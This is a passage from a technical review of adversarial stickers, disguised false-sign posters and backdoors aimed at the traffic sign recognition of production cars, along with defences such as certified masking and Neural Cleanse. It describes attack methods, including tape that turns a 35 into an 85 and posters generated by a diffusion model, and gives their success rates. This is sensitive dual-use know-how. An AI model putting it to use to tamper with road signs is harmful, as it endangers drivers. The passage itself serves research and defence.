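Tests on research models can't show whether an outsider's sticker will fool a particular car, because a production car has its own camera, software and rule for when to display a sign. Several groups have therefore driven real cars past altered signs. They tested only evasion attacks, since planting a backdoor would have required access to a manufacturer's training process.

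### One car at a time

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues computed grey smudges that made classifiers they had trained mistake one speed limit for another. They expected fewer than 5% of the patterns to work on a real car, so they screened them before printing. They showed about 1,500 on a television, photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away, and kept about 100 that fooled a different classifier from more than 90% of the camera positions. They chose some of these by eye, printed them at full size and drove a production car past them at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in the Negev desert.

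About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and the successful ones worked on almost every lap. All the printed signs had already passed the screening, so this figure is a poor guide to how often an unscreened pattern would work. It also includes signs that froze the car's recognition system for about a minute, which the researchers hadn't intended and couldn't explain. They counted the attack as a failure when the car ignored a sign, although studies of hiding attacks count that outcome as a success.

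A year later, McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) described tests on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems.) Both cars used a camera system from the supplier Mobileye with an EyeQ3 chip. The security company's researchers had designed stickers that made their own webcam classifier misread a 35 mph sign, and the stickers also worked on the Teslas, which displayed 85. The researchers then removed stickers to see how few the attack needed. It still worked with a single piece of black tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3.

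The production system was easier to fool than the laboratory webcam classifier, which had needed four stickers in particular places. The tape is also unusual for an adversarial sticker because nobody computed its pattern. It probably worked because a 3 with a longer middle bar looks a little like an 8. A scratch or smear of dirt in the same place might have had the same effect.

If the driver double-tapped the cruise-control lever, the Tesla set its cruising speed to the misread limit and began accelerating towards 85 mph. Stumpf (2020), in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, notes that the test ended at 50 mph and that cruise control also responds to other information, above all a car in front. The tape would not, then, have made the Tesla drive into stopped traffic. Fortune (2020) reported that McAfee did not consider the flaw a serious risk to motorists.

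Stumpf estimates that about 50,000 Teslas had the vulnerable system, and that up to 5.7 million vehicles of all makes might contain the chip. Nobody appeared to have repeated the test on the other makes, which may process the camera's output differently. McAfee also tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newest camera, which wasn't fooled, but McAfee calls that testing very limited.

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested an unnamed 2021 car. It recognised only speed limit signs and displayed the limit after passing the sign. The researchers altered a "40" sign in two ways, one meant to hide it and the other to produce any wrong label. The car failed to display 40 both times. When Wang and colleagues later asked, the researchers said they had tried each attack once.

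The same study reports much higher success rates against YOLO v5, the detector on which Jia and colleagues designed the patterns, than against the car. In a road test at 20 to 30 km/h, they ran YOLO v5 on video filmed from a moving vehicle. The hiding pattern succeeded in 96.5% of frames and a targeted pattern in 92.9%.

They also tried the patterns on four other research detectors. The hiding pattern worked in 71% to 98% of frames, while the targeted pattern worked in at most 59% and never worked on one detector. Their explanation is that a hiding attack only has to remove a sign's features, whereas a targeted or appearing attack also has to imitate those of another sign. If this is right, an outsider should find it easier to make a car miss a sign than to make it see a false one.

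Each of these tests shows that an attack designed without access to a car's software can work on at least one car. The tests can't show how common vulnerable cars are, and a group whose only test car read every sign correctly might not have published the result.

### Four cars and thirty combinations

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They list five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they tested. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, so the team had five functions to attack.

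Wang and colleagues chose three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests: the version of RP2 for detectors, the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* and the one by Jia and colleagues. None of the original groups had released their code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks with advice from the designers. The team designed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two surrogates and five functions gave 30 combinations.

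The researchers tested the cars on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each run began about 50 metres from the sign, and the car approached at 5 mph, the structure's speed limit. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it, which meant before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. They did three runs for each combination. With clean signs, every function worked in all three runs.

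Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in every run and two succeeded in every run. The successful patches were RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and the *Seeing isn't Believing* attack designed on YOLO v5. Each hid the stop sign from the car that recognised both types of sign. When the researchers swapped the surrogates, both attacks failed on that car. They also failed on its speed limit function.

The overall success rate was therefore 2 out of 30, or 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other research models. These two figures use different units, because the older one is based on frames and the newer one on complete approaches, so part of the gap comes from the way of counting. But the results for individual attacks are also discouraging for an attacker who has to choose one in advance:

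| Hiding attack | Transfer between research models, original paper | Successful combinations on production cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attack that had worked best on research models had also worked on a production car in 2021, but it failed on all four cars in this test. RP2, which had the worst record on research models, made one car miss a stop sign all three times.

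### What the cars keep in memory

Wang and colleagues suspected that the way the cars handled frames partly caused the failures. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds and then hid the sign. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, then drove past where the sign had been.

Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. A speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the empty spot, even a minute after the sign had disappeared. A stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed its position. This happened in every run, including those in which the sign had been visible for only one second. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections of the same object across frames, typically retains an object for less than three seconds. The longer retention, called spatial memorization, lasts until the car reaches the sign's position.

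Remembering a sign after it leaves the camera's view is sensible for drivers, because a lorry may block a stop sign just before the junction, and a new speed limit applies only once the car has passed the sign. It also means that one clear view can defeat a hiding attack, and that an appearing attack has to work only once.

Spatial memorization can't explain all the results. The fourth car, which recognised only stop signs, didn't keep them in memory, yet all six patches failed on it. It isn't a perfect control, because a brief display of the sign would probably have counted as a failed attack on that car too. The only function that the patches defeated did use spatial memorization. Many of the patches may have failed to transfer, in which case the car would have detected the sign whether or not it memorized signs.

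### From frames to a whole approach

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures that other researchers can calculate without a car. Suppose a recogniser can first detect a clean sign at distance $d$, the car travels at speed $v$, and it needs to detect the sign for a time $t$ to put it in memory. The car covers a distance $vt$ in that time, so the approach contains

$$m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

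segments, each long enough for the car to memorize the sign. Let $f_j$ be the attack's success rate in segment $j$. If the segments are independent, a hiding attack succeeds in all of them with probability $f_1 f_2 \cdots f_m$. An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment, so it succeeds with probability $1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_m)$.

Researchers usually measure success over convenient distances, such as every 5 metres, which may not match these segments. If there are $n$ measured ranges, each one represents $m/n$ segments, so its success rate gets that exponent:

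$$\mathrm{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(f_{HA}^{\,i}\big)^{d/(nvt)}$$

$$\mathrm{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1-f_{AA}^{\,i}\big)^{d/(nvt)}$$

HA stands for hiding attack and AA for appearing attack. Take an approach with five segments and an attack that works half the time in each. The hiding attack succeeds on

$$0.5^5 = 3.1\%$$

of approaches, and the appearing attack on

$$1 - 0.5^5 = 96.9\%.$$

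A study that averaged over frames would report 50% for both. If success rates in each segment are equal, the appearing attack always does at least as well as the other, because working in every segment includes working in at least one.

The researchers then printed the three hiding attacks for stop signs and measured them outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres. They tested each attack on the kind of model it was designed for and on six other detectors. They didn't know the exact value of $t$, so they averaged the results over values from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

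| Hiding attack | Original model, frames | Original model, whole approach | Six other models, frames | Six other models, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 falls from 56.8% to 6.6% because it works poorly at close range. It hid the sign in all frames between 25 and 30 metres away but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The rates for each range are multiplied together, so one low rate is enough to make the result low. Even an attacker who knows the model's weights can therefore have a patch that works in most frames but fails on most approaches.

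The calculated figures are less certain than the measured ones because they depend heavily on $t$. At 30 mph, the formula gives RP2 a success rate of about 15% if the car needs a full second to memorize a sign, and about 2% if it needs half a second. Success in neighbouring segments is probably correlated, which would make hiding a sign easier than the formula predicts.

The measure also counts a late detection as a complete defence, even if a stop sign first appears on the display too late for the driver to stop at the line. Late detection matters much less for a speed limit sign.

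*Seeing isn't Believing* includes both a hiding attack and an appearing attack. On the original model, the hiding attack is about three times as strong when measured frame by frame, but the appearing attack is stronger over a whole approach, with a calculated success rate of 87.6% compared with 45.1% for hiding. On the other six detectors, the whole-approach rates are 64.2% for appearing and 12.4% for hiding. Nesting one pattern inside another to cover long and short range also helps less over a whole approach. It raised the share of frames in which an RP2 poster appeared as a stop sign by about 22%, but raised whole-approach success only from 98.2% to 100%.

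Wang and colleagues didn't test attacks that change one sign into another, such as a stop sign into a speed limit. The effect of these attacks would depend on whether the car replaces the reading in its memory with a later one. If the car keeps the first reading, the sticker has to work at long range, where the car first detects the sign. If later readings replace it, the last reading before the car passes the sign decides the outcome for speed limits. For stop signs, the car might show the driver the right and wrong signs alternately or together.

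Spatial memorization should affect planted backdoors in the same way, because a trigger that hides a stop sign has to work throughout the car's approach. The glowing ink hearts that Yuan and colleagues tested were much less effective at long range.

### How far the four cars can be trusted

Three runs per combination is a small number. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. Wang and colleagues reply that no combination gave a mixed result, which would be surprising if many of the attacks had middling success rates. They also point out that the tests already took more than two hours per car, and that the light would have changed during a much longer session.

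The low speed matters more, as their formula shows. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph but just over 2 seconds at 30 mph. The slow approach gave the cars about six times as many opportunities to memorize the sign, so hiding attacks might succeed more often at normal speeds. But driving faster also blurs the image, which could weaken the patches, and nobody has measured the combined effect on these cars.

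The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts all sales by five brands, although they tested one model from each of four brands. A manufacturer may use different cameras and software in different models, so I wouldn't treat 33.2% as a minimum.

Because the cars are anonymous, other researchers can't repeat the test on the vulnerable model or check whether its manufacturer has fixed the problem. Wang and colleagues reported their results to all four manufacturers. Maps probably didn't help the cars, since no map would have shown temporary signs on the roof of a parking structure.

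The rebuilt attacks may also have been weaker than the originals. When the researchers first checked their version of the attack by Jia and colleagues, it succeeded 98.7% of the time, almost the same rate as in the original paper. In the later outdoor test on stop signs, it hid the sign in only 47.5% of frames. Some attacks could therefore have failed on production cars because the copies were weak rather than because of the cars' defences.

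### False signs that look like street art

If one detection is enough, an attacker should do better by adding a false sign than by hiding a real one. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) presents such an attack, DiffSign, which produces pictures that are meant to pass for logos or graffiti but that a recogniser detects as traffic signs.

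DiffSign uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions by gradually removing random noise. The attacker describes something like a stop sign but replaces the word "STOP" with another feature, such as a painted ghost. A program then adjusts the starting noise, and one of the model's text inputs, to reduce

$$L = L_s + \lambda L_d.$$

The detection loss $L_d$ is high when YOLO v5 gives the picture a low score for the intended sign. The similarity loss $L_s$ is high when the picture doesn't match the attacker's replacement feature, as measured by CLIP, a model that compares images with text. The program also crops the picture to its main object, because the search otherwise tends to scatter small false signs across the background.

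In digital tests with stop signs, the full method succeeded 82.2% of the time. Without the detection loss, success fell to 0.9%, so an ordinary generated picture of this sort would rarely fool the detector. Without the similarity loss, success rose to 88.6%, but the pictures often contained the word "STOP", which gives the attack away. Stable Diffusion had learned little about Chinese speed limit signs, and the method at first succeeded with them only 14.6% of the time. Starting the search from a picture of a real sign raised success to 82.5%.

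Ma and colleagues printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres wide and drove two production cars past them. They tested one car with a false 5 km/h limit, because it had no stop sign function, and the other with a false "Children Crossing" sign. They placed the posters in front of the car or to one side, drove past ten times in each arrangement, and moved the car away after every run to clear its memory. A researcher in the back seat watched the displays, which showed the false signs in 97% of runs.

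This result agrees with the prediction that appearing attacks are easier, and it counts against what Jia and colleagues expected, which was that these attacks would transfer poorly. It doesn't show that spatial memorization is the reason. In digital tests across eight research detectors, DiffSign succeeded in an average of 82.7% of frames, compared with 17.0% for the older poster from *Seeing isn't Believing*. A poster that works in more than four-fifths of frames would fool a car whether it takes a majority vote across frames or needs only a single detection.

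The comparison with the 6.67% for hiding attacks has other weaknesses. The two studies used different signs and different generations of attacks, and Ma and colleagues don't say whether any of the cars were the same. They also didn't test the cars with an older poster or a harmless picture of the same shape. A better test would try a hiding attack and an appearing attack with similar per-frame success rates on the same car.

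The disguise is only partly convincing. Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether each picture contained a real sign of the relevant type. For DiffSign, 21% said yes, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. Asked whether the DiffSign picture was likely to appear in daily life, 41% said yes, compared with 12% to 18% for older attacks without readable text. The participants were looking for signs in pictures, which is different from passing a poster while driving.

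Another test, in which the researchers removed one feature at a time from descriptions of a stop sign, suggests why people and software disagree. Without the text, only 19% of people recognised the sign, but the detector still did 82% of the time. Without the octagonal shape, the detector's rate fell to 62%. DiffSign therefore works partly by keeping the visible features that the software relies on and removing the one that matters most to people.

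A false sign affects a car's driving only if the car detects it early enough to respond. In a driving simulator, DiffSign caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs, while the older posters caused none. The simulated car detected the older posters only at short range, when it had too little time to respond.

### What happens on public roads

Outside tests, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone using a computed sticker to make a car misread a sign, or of a planted backdoor in a driving model in use. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no sticker attack has happened, because a driver who sees the wrong limit on the dashboard will probably ignore it, and a road worker who finds a sticker on a sign will probably take it for vandalism.

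People do interfere with automated cars, but by simpler methods. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who pulls in front of driverless taxis, surrounds them with traffic cones and throws eggs at them. He egged Waymo's cars seven times in October 2026, and a company representative put the total cost at about $2,000. The cones work because the cars recognise them correctly and treat the space as closed, so making the recogniser more resistant to computed patterns wouldn't help.

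False signs can also fool people. In October 2026, Auto24's *Идеальный подлог* ("The Perfect Forgery") reported that somebody had put up a convincing fake 70 km/h sign in the German town of Haldensleben. A mobile speed camera caught about 400 drivers. The authorities cancelled the fines because the police couldn't establish when the sign had appeared. A car that displayed 70 there would have read the sign correctly and still given its driver the wrong limit.

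Sign recognition can also fail for more ordinary, accidental reasons. *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)* (Menon, 2026) gives a covered sign and a covered sensor as examples. To the driver, these failures can look the same as a successful hiding attack.

Knowing how often speed-assistance systems misread unaltered signs on ordinary roads would help show whether attacks add much to this risk, but public measurements are lacking. The clean runs by Wang and colleagues come closest. The display was correct in all 15, but these were slow approaches to well-placed signs in good light. Even under those conditions, a true error rate of 18% would produce 15 correct readings in a row about one time in 20.

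Without a known error rate, attacks are also hard to recognise afterwards. If a car misreads a sign with tape on it, the car might have misread the clean sign too, or any piece of tape might have had the same effect. McAfee tested the second possibility on its webcam classifier, which still read the sign correctly when the researchers placed stickers at random.

### Is it easier to knock the sign down?

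The tests on production cars strengthen the objection that covering or removing a sign is easier than computing a sticker for it. Across four cars, 28 of the 30 combinations failed, and spatial memorization gives a car repeated chances to detect a sign that is still standing. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* points out that every model will miss a sign lying on the ground, at any distance and in any light.

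The same paper accepts one reply, which is that a subtle alteration may be easier to deny and may go undiscovered for longer. McAfee offers informal support, since many people who saw the taped sign didn't realise anyone had altered it.

An appearing attack doesn't need a real sign. *Rogue Signs* (2018) tested printed logos and custom-made signs that a recogniser would mistake for traffic signs. The researchers put the posters on a pole and drove towards them at about 10 mph, starting some 80 feet away. Among the frames in which their detector found a sign, the classifier gave the attacker's label to 56.6% for the logos and 95.2% for the custom signs. The test used the researchers' own recogniser and two examples of each attack, but DiffSign has since produced the same kind of error in production cars.

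An ordinary forged sign, like the one in Haldensleben, would fool cars and takes no computation to make. A disguised sign is therefore worth the extra effort only if the attacker wants automated cars to respond while people don't. Ma and colleagues give the example of a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway. Human drivers would see street art and keep going, and one might hit an automated car that had braked ahead.

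## Experiments on detecting and blocking each attack

Defenders have three chances to stop an attack on a road sign. People may notice something wrong with the sign. Software may flag the altered image or read it correctly anyway. An inspector may find the weakness in the model before the model goes into a car.

### What people notice

Researchers have rarely measured how often people notice an altered sign, and the participants in DiffSign's user study were looking at pictures, not driving. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* assumes that most people would see stickers on a stop sign as vandalism and would find a poster over the whole sign highly suspicious, but tests neither assumption.

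A driver may notice a yellow note on a sign without finding it suspicious. Someone who checks the training images is more likely to discover a backdoor than a driver is, unless the attacker altered only correctly labelled pictures.

### What an inspector can find

Someone inspecting a model for backdoors is looking for something another person planted. The model either contains a backdoor or does not, though some cryptographic constructions make it impossible to tell efficiently.

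A model without a backdoor is still sensitive to some changes in the image. An inspector who searches for a sticker that fools it will almost always find one if the sticker can be large enough, so it is more useful to measure how large a change the model can withstand. Because there is no planted fault to remove, the developer has to train the model differently or add a procedure that limits how much a small part of the image can affect the label.

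Most research on sticker defences aims to make the model read altered signs correctly, while much of the research on backdoor defences aims to detect tampering.

### Training on computed rectangles

In adversarial training, a program repeatedly looks for the change that most harms the current model, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\Theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(F_\Theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

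The protection depends on $\Delta$, the set of changes the program may try. Developers usually let it change every pixel by a small amount. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks* tested models trained this way on images of stop signs with simulated RP2 stickers. Against the stronger attacks, even the best of these models classified fewer than half the signs correctly. Smoothing did somewhat better, at just over 60%.

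The adversarial training had worked, but against small changes across the whole image rather than the much larger change a sticker makes to a small area. When the researchers altered every pixel of face photographs by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, an ordinary face recogniser identified 13.6% of the faces and an adversarially trained one identified 89.4%.

The program can place one rectangle anywhere in the image and fill it with a strong computed pattern. For road signs, the rectangle was 7 by 7 pixels, about 5% of the image. Computing a full pattern for every position would take too long, so the program first slides a plain grey rectangle across the image to find where it does the most harm, then computes a pattern only for that position.

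A model trained on these rectangles correctly classified more than 90% of the stickered stop signs and all of the clean ones. Its accuracy across all sign types was about 95%, compared with 98.7% for the ordinary model. RP2's stickers are not a single 7 by 7 square, so the protection carried over to a shape not used in training. But it was sensitive to the choice of rectangle, and training with a 10 by 5 one gave noticeably less protection.

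The test used only 40 stop signs, so a score of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 76% to 97%. The researchers didn't print any stickers, but they argue that their figures are a lower bound because a printed sticker also has to work from many viewpoints. This argument is reasonable for the kind of stickers they tested, but it doesn't cover much larger stickers or light projected over the whole sign.

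### Masks that come with a guarantee

Attackers who know which defence they face have often defeated it, according to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov and to *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026). A certified defence avoids this problem by proving that no patch up to a given size can change the answer for a particular image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends such defences to images with several labels, notes that the proof also holds against attacks nobody has invented yet.

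Saxena and colleagues used PatchCleanser, a 2022 method that works with any classifier. It covers part of the image with a blank square, called a mask, and runs the classifier on the result. On an image of 32 by 32 pixels, they used 36 masks of 9 by 9 pixels, spaced so that every patch of 5 by 5 pixels fits entirely inside at least one mask.

If all 36 masked copies get the same label, the program returns it. Otherwise, for each mask that gives a label different from the majority, the program adds every possible second mask. If the label stays the same with every second mask, the program returns that label. If each of the minority labels changes with at least one second mask, the program returns the majority label.

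To certify an image, the defender starts with a clean copy and its correct label, and tries all 666 combinations of one or two masks. If the classifier is right every time, no patch that fits under a mask can change the final answer. Suppose an attacker adds one:

- Some mask covers the patch completely. With that mask in place, the image is identical to a masked clean image, so the classifier gives the correct label, and keeps giving it whatever second mask the program adds.
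- A wrong label can come only from a mask that leaves some of the patch showing. Adding the mask that covers the patch then restores the correct label, so the wrong label fails the check.
- If the majority is wrong, the correct label is a dissenter and passes. If the majority is correct, every wrong dissenter fails. If all 36 labels agree, they must be correct, because one of them comes from the mask over the patch.

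With ordinary classifiers, this guarantee covered almost no road signs. A mask over the middle of a speed limit sign hides the digits, so 30, 50 and 80 look the same. The small network that Saxena and colleagues tested made errors on 50% to 59% of images with a mask over the centre, compared with about 3% with a mask at the border. It could not certify any of the 651 speed limit images. They therefore trained new classifiers on signs with two masks, placing more of the masks near the centre. The results are for 2,000 GTSRB images.

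| Classifier and training | Clean images, no masks | Clean images, with masks | Certified | Attacked images, with masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
| Small network, masked signs | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, masked signs | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

The certified figure is the most important one, because it holds for any patch of the permitted size. The figures for attacked images come from a weaker test, since Saxena and colleagues designed those patches against the classifier without the masking procedure. If an image fails certification, the defender has no proof that it is safe, but it may still be hard to attack.

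The protection reduces accuracy when nobody is attacking. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 99.2% of clean signs correctly, while the protected one classifies 93.7% correctly, so it makes about eight times as many errors. The protection also runs the classifier at least 36 times per image, and up to 666 times if the predictions for the masked copies differ. A car that examines many frames a second would need much more computing power.

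The guarantee covers one square patch. If a 76-centimetre stop sign fills the image, the patch can be about 12 centimetres wide, so the guarantee would cover McAfee's two-inch piece of tape but not the several stickers that RP2 puts on one sign. The tests were digital and used cropped images of signs. The figures are for single images, whereas a car with spatial memorization may register a sign after detecting it in only one frame.

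A driver can't check the certificate on the road, because certification starts from a clean image with a known label. *MRCert* (2026) studies how to certify images that may already contain a patch. In tests on general photographs, its clean accuracy was about 10 points higher than that of a rival method with the same aim. It also warns that a defence can certify the wrong answer if the classifier misreads the clean image.

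### Learning from descriptions of signs

LAMDA tries to make a sign classifier more robust without showing it any attacks and without slowing it down. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, start by asking a vision-language model to describe each type of sign in a sentence, such as "Octagonal red sign; mandatory stop." A text encoder, a network that turns text into lists of numbers, converts the descriptions and the names of the signs into fixed reference points. Training then uses three losses:

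$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{align}} + \mu L_{\mathrm{proto}}$$

$L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss. $L_{\mathrm{align}}$ is low when the network's internal representation of a sign is close to the description of its type and far from those of other types. $L_{\mathrm{proto}}$ is low when the scores reflect how similar the signs' names are. After training, the developer discards the text and keeps an ordinary classifier.

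MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested four networks on GTSRB and LISA against shadows, patterns of natural light and RP2 patches. The defence LAMDA improved accuracy over ordinary training in all 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack, while each of the nine other defences lowered it in at least one. LAMDA's gains ranged from 1 to 13 percentage points. For a ResNet-18 trained on GTSRB, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 73.9% under shadows, but only from 50.4% to 54.8% with RP2 patches.

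The descriptions themselves seem to matter. When the researchers replaced them with irrelevant text, accuracy under shadows was 6.4 points lower than with ordinary training, rather than 12.5 points higher. The reported gains on GTSRB imply that all four networks reached a clean accuracy of 99.99%, or about one error in 10,000 images. Such uniform and nearly perfect scores are unusual enough to justify repeating the experiment.

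The physical test used a real Speed Limit 35 sign with two printed bars stuck on it, covering about 19% of its surface. The sign was photographed from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres, and four networks classified the photographs. The ordinary networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases and the LAMDA networks in 12. Because the 16 readings come from only four photographs of one sign with one pair of bars, they are much weaker evidence than 16 separate trials.

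The more serious limitation is that MohajerAnsari and colleagues designed every attack on a fixed model other than the LAMDA network. Their results show that patches transfer less well to a LAMDA network, which helps against an outsider who can't inspect the car's software. The researchers leave testing patches designed for the LAMDA network to future work. They also compared only methods that train on clean images, which excluded adversarial training, so the results don't show whether LAMDA protects better than training on computed rectangles.

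### Searching a model for its trigger

Sticker defences can ignore how a model became vulnerable, but someone inspecting a model for a backdoor needs evidence of a planted trigger. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut to its target label. Making a model classify every kind of sign as a "speed limit" normally takes a large change to the image, but if the model has a backdoor for that label, a change the size of the trigger is enough.

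The inspector needs the model and some correctly labelled clean images, but not the poisoned training data. The method has three steps.

1. Choose a label $y^*$ and search for the smallest patch that gives other signs that label. The patch has a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$, whose values run from 0 (leave the pixel alone) to 1 (replace it completely):

$$\min_{m,\,t}\; \sum_i L\big(F_\Theta((1-m)\cdot x_i + m \cdot t),\, y^*\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

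The program adjusts $\lambda$ so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images while staying as small as possible. The size $|m|$ is the sum of the mask values.

2. Repeat the search for every label. For GTSRB, this gives 43 patches.

3. Check whether any patch is unusually small. The program takes the median size, then the median distance of all the sizes from it, known as the MAD. The anomaly index of a label with patch size $s$ is

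$$\frac{|s - \mathrm{median}|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

The constant puts the result on the same scale as a standard deviation. The program flags a label if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

Suppose the median patch size is 80 and the median absolute deviation is 12. A patch of size 14.7 would have an index of $65.3 / 17.8$, or about 3.7, and the program would flag its label.

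The researchers tested road signs using a backdoor triggered by a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the corner of the image. The backdoor worked on 97.4% of signs and lowered clean accuracy only from 96.8% to 96.5%. The search recovered a patch in the same place, with a size of 14.7 compared with 16 for the original, and flagged only the attacker's label. All six backdoored models in the study, including digit and face recognisers, scored above 3, while the matching clean models scored below 2.

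The recovered patch doesn't always look like the trigger. In two face recognisers that other researchers had backdoored, the patch was in a different place from the trigger and at most about a tenth of its size. It still activated the same neurons, so the search had found a smaller pattern that activated the same backdoor.

The method works best on small triggers that affect every type of sign. On GTSRB, it stopped flagging the backdoor once the square trigger covered about a fifth of the image. A backdoor that affects only stop signs, as in the Post-it attack, requires a separate search for each pair of true and wrong labels, or 1,806 searches instead of 43. This version worked for Wang, Yao and colleagues, but they tested it only on handwritten digits. Wang, Mei and colleagues note in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that searches for a fixed pattern also miss backdoors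 triggered by an image's style.

Other inspection methods look for a backdoor without reconstructing the trigger. In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020) feed a set of standard test images into the network and judge from its output whether it has a backdoor. An inspector using this method learns less about what to look for on a real sign.

### Why clean models cause false alarms

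The first step of Neural Cleanse is almost the same calculation as designing an adversarial sticker. In both cases, a program keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts pixels until many images get one chosen wrong label. Neural Cleanse also penalizes the size of the patch, while a sticker designer accounts for printing and viewing angle. The search finds patches even for a clean model, so the test depends on whether one patch is unusually small compared with the others.

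Sometimes the search recovers a convincing "trigger" for a class that nobody poisoned. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports one that worked almost perfectly. In another case, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the recovered trigger for "airplane" looked like an airplane because the search had found part of what the model had correctly learned.

*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) interprets an index above 2 as a more than 95% chance that the model has a backdoor. That is too strong. The 95% figure describes a single value drawn from a bell curve, but the inspector tests every label and looks for the most extreme one. If the 43 patch sizes of a clean GTSRB model were independent draws from a bell curve, the chance that at least one would be small enough to raise an alarm is

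$$1 - 0.977^{43} \approx 63\%$$

The clean models in the original study did better than this, probably because real patch sizes don't follow a bell curve. But there were too few of them to establish a reliable false alarm rate. In one of the backdoored face recognisers, the program flagged 23 untampered labels along with the tampered one.

When backdoors are rare, even a false alarm rate of a few per cent, which was common in the TrojAI programme, can make most alarms false. Suppose 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, and a test catches all of them but also flags 5% of clean models. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 10 backdoored ones and about 50 clean ones, so about five out of six alarms would be false.

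Wang, Yao and colleagues argue that a false alarm is still useful because it identifies a label that is easy to attack. This is a good argument if the inspector wants a safer model, and retraining to protect the wrongly flagged labels reduced clean accuracy by less than 1%. The argument doesn't help an inspector who has to decide whether a supplier tampered with the data. Comparing the suspect model with a clean reference model, as Borji did for handwritten digits, would give better evidence, but a customer often doesn't have one.

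Adversarial training reduces the problem only partly. Tao and colleagues searched for patches in five ImageNet classifiers that had been adversarially trained at different strengths. In the models with weaker adversarial training, they still found patches no bigger than typical planted triggers that worked on more than 70% of images. Only the strongest training made the necessary patch much larger than those triggers, and it substantially reduced accuracy.

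### Checking images as they arrive

STRIP, an input test introduced in 2019, looks for a trigger while the model is in use. It blends each incoming image with many clean images, one at a time, and records the label the model gives each blend. A blend of two ordinary signs is hard to classify, so the label tends to change from one blend to the next. If the incoming image contains a strong trigger, the model keeps giving the attacker's label.

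STRIP measures this variation with entropy. If $p_k$ is the model's score for label $k$, the entropy of an answer in bits is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

A model that is certain of one label has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its score equally among eight labels has an entropy of 3. STRIP averages this entropy over the blends and raises an alarm if the average is unusually low. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or look at the weights. But a computed sticker that works on many different signs could also dominate the blends, so an alarm wouldn't prove that anyone had tampered with the model.

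Neural Cleanse includes an input test that finds the neurons that respond most strongly to the recovered patch and rejects any image that activates them too much. On the four models that Wang, Yao and colleagues had backdoored themselves, the test missed fewer than 1.7% of triggered images when set to reject 5% of clean ones. Rejecting one clean sign in twenty would be a serious nuisance in a car. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks* points out that even a system with perfect detection still needs a way to respond to the images it flags.

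### Pruning and retraining

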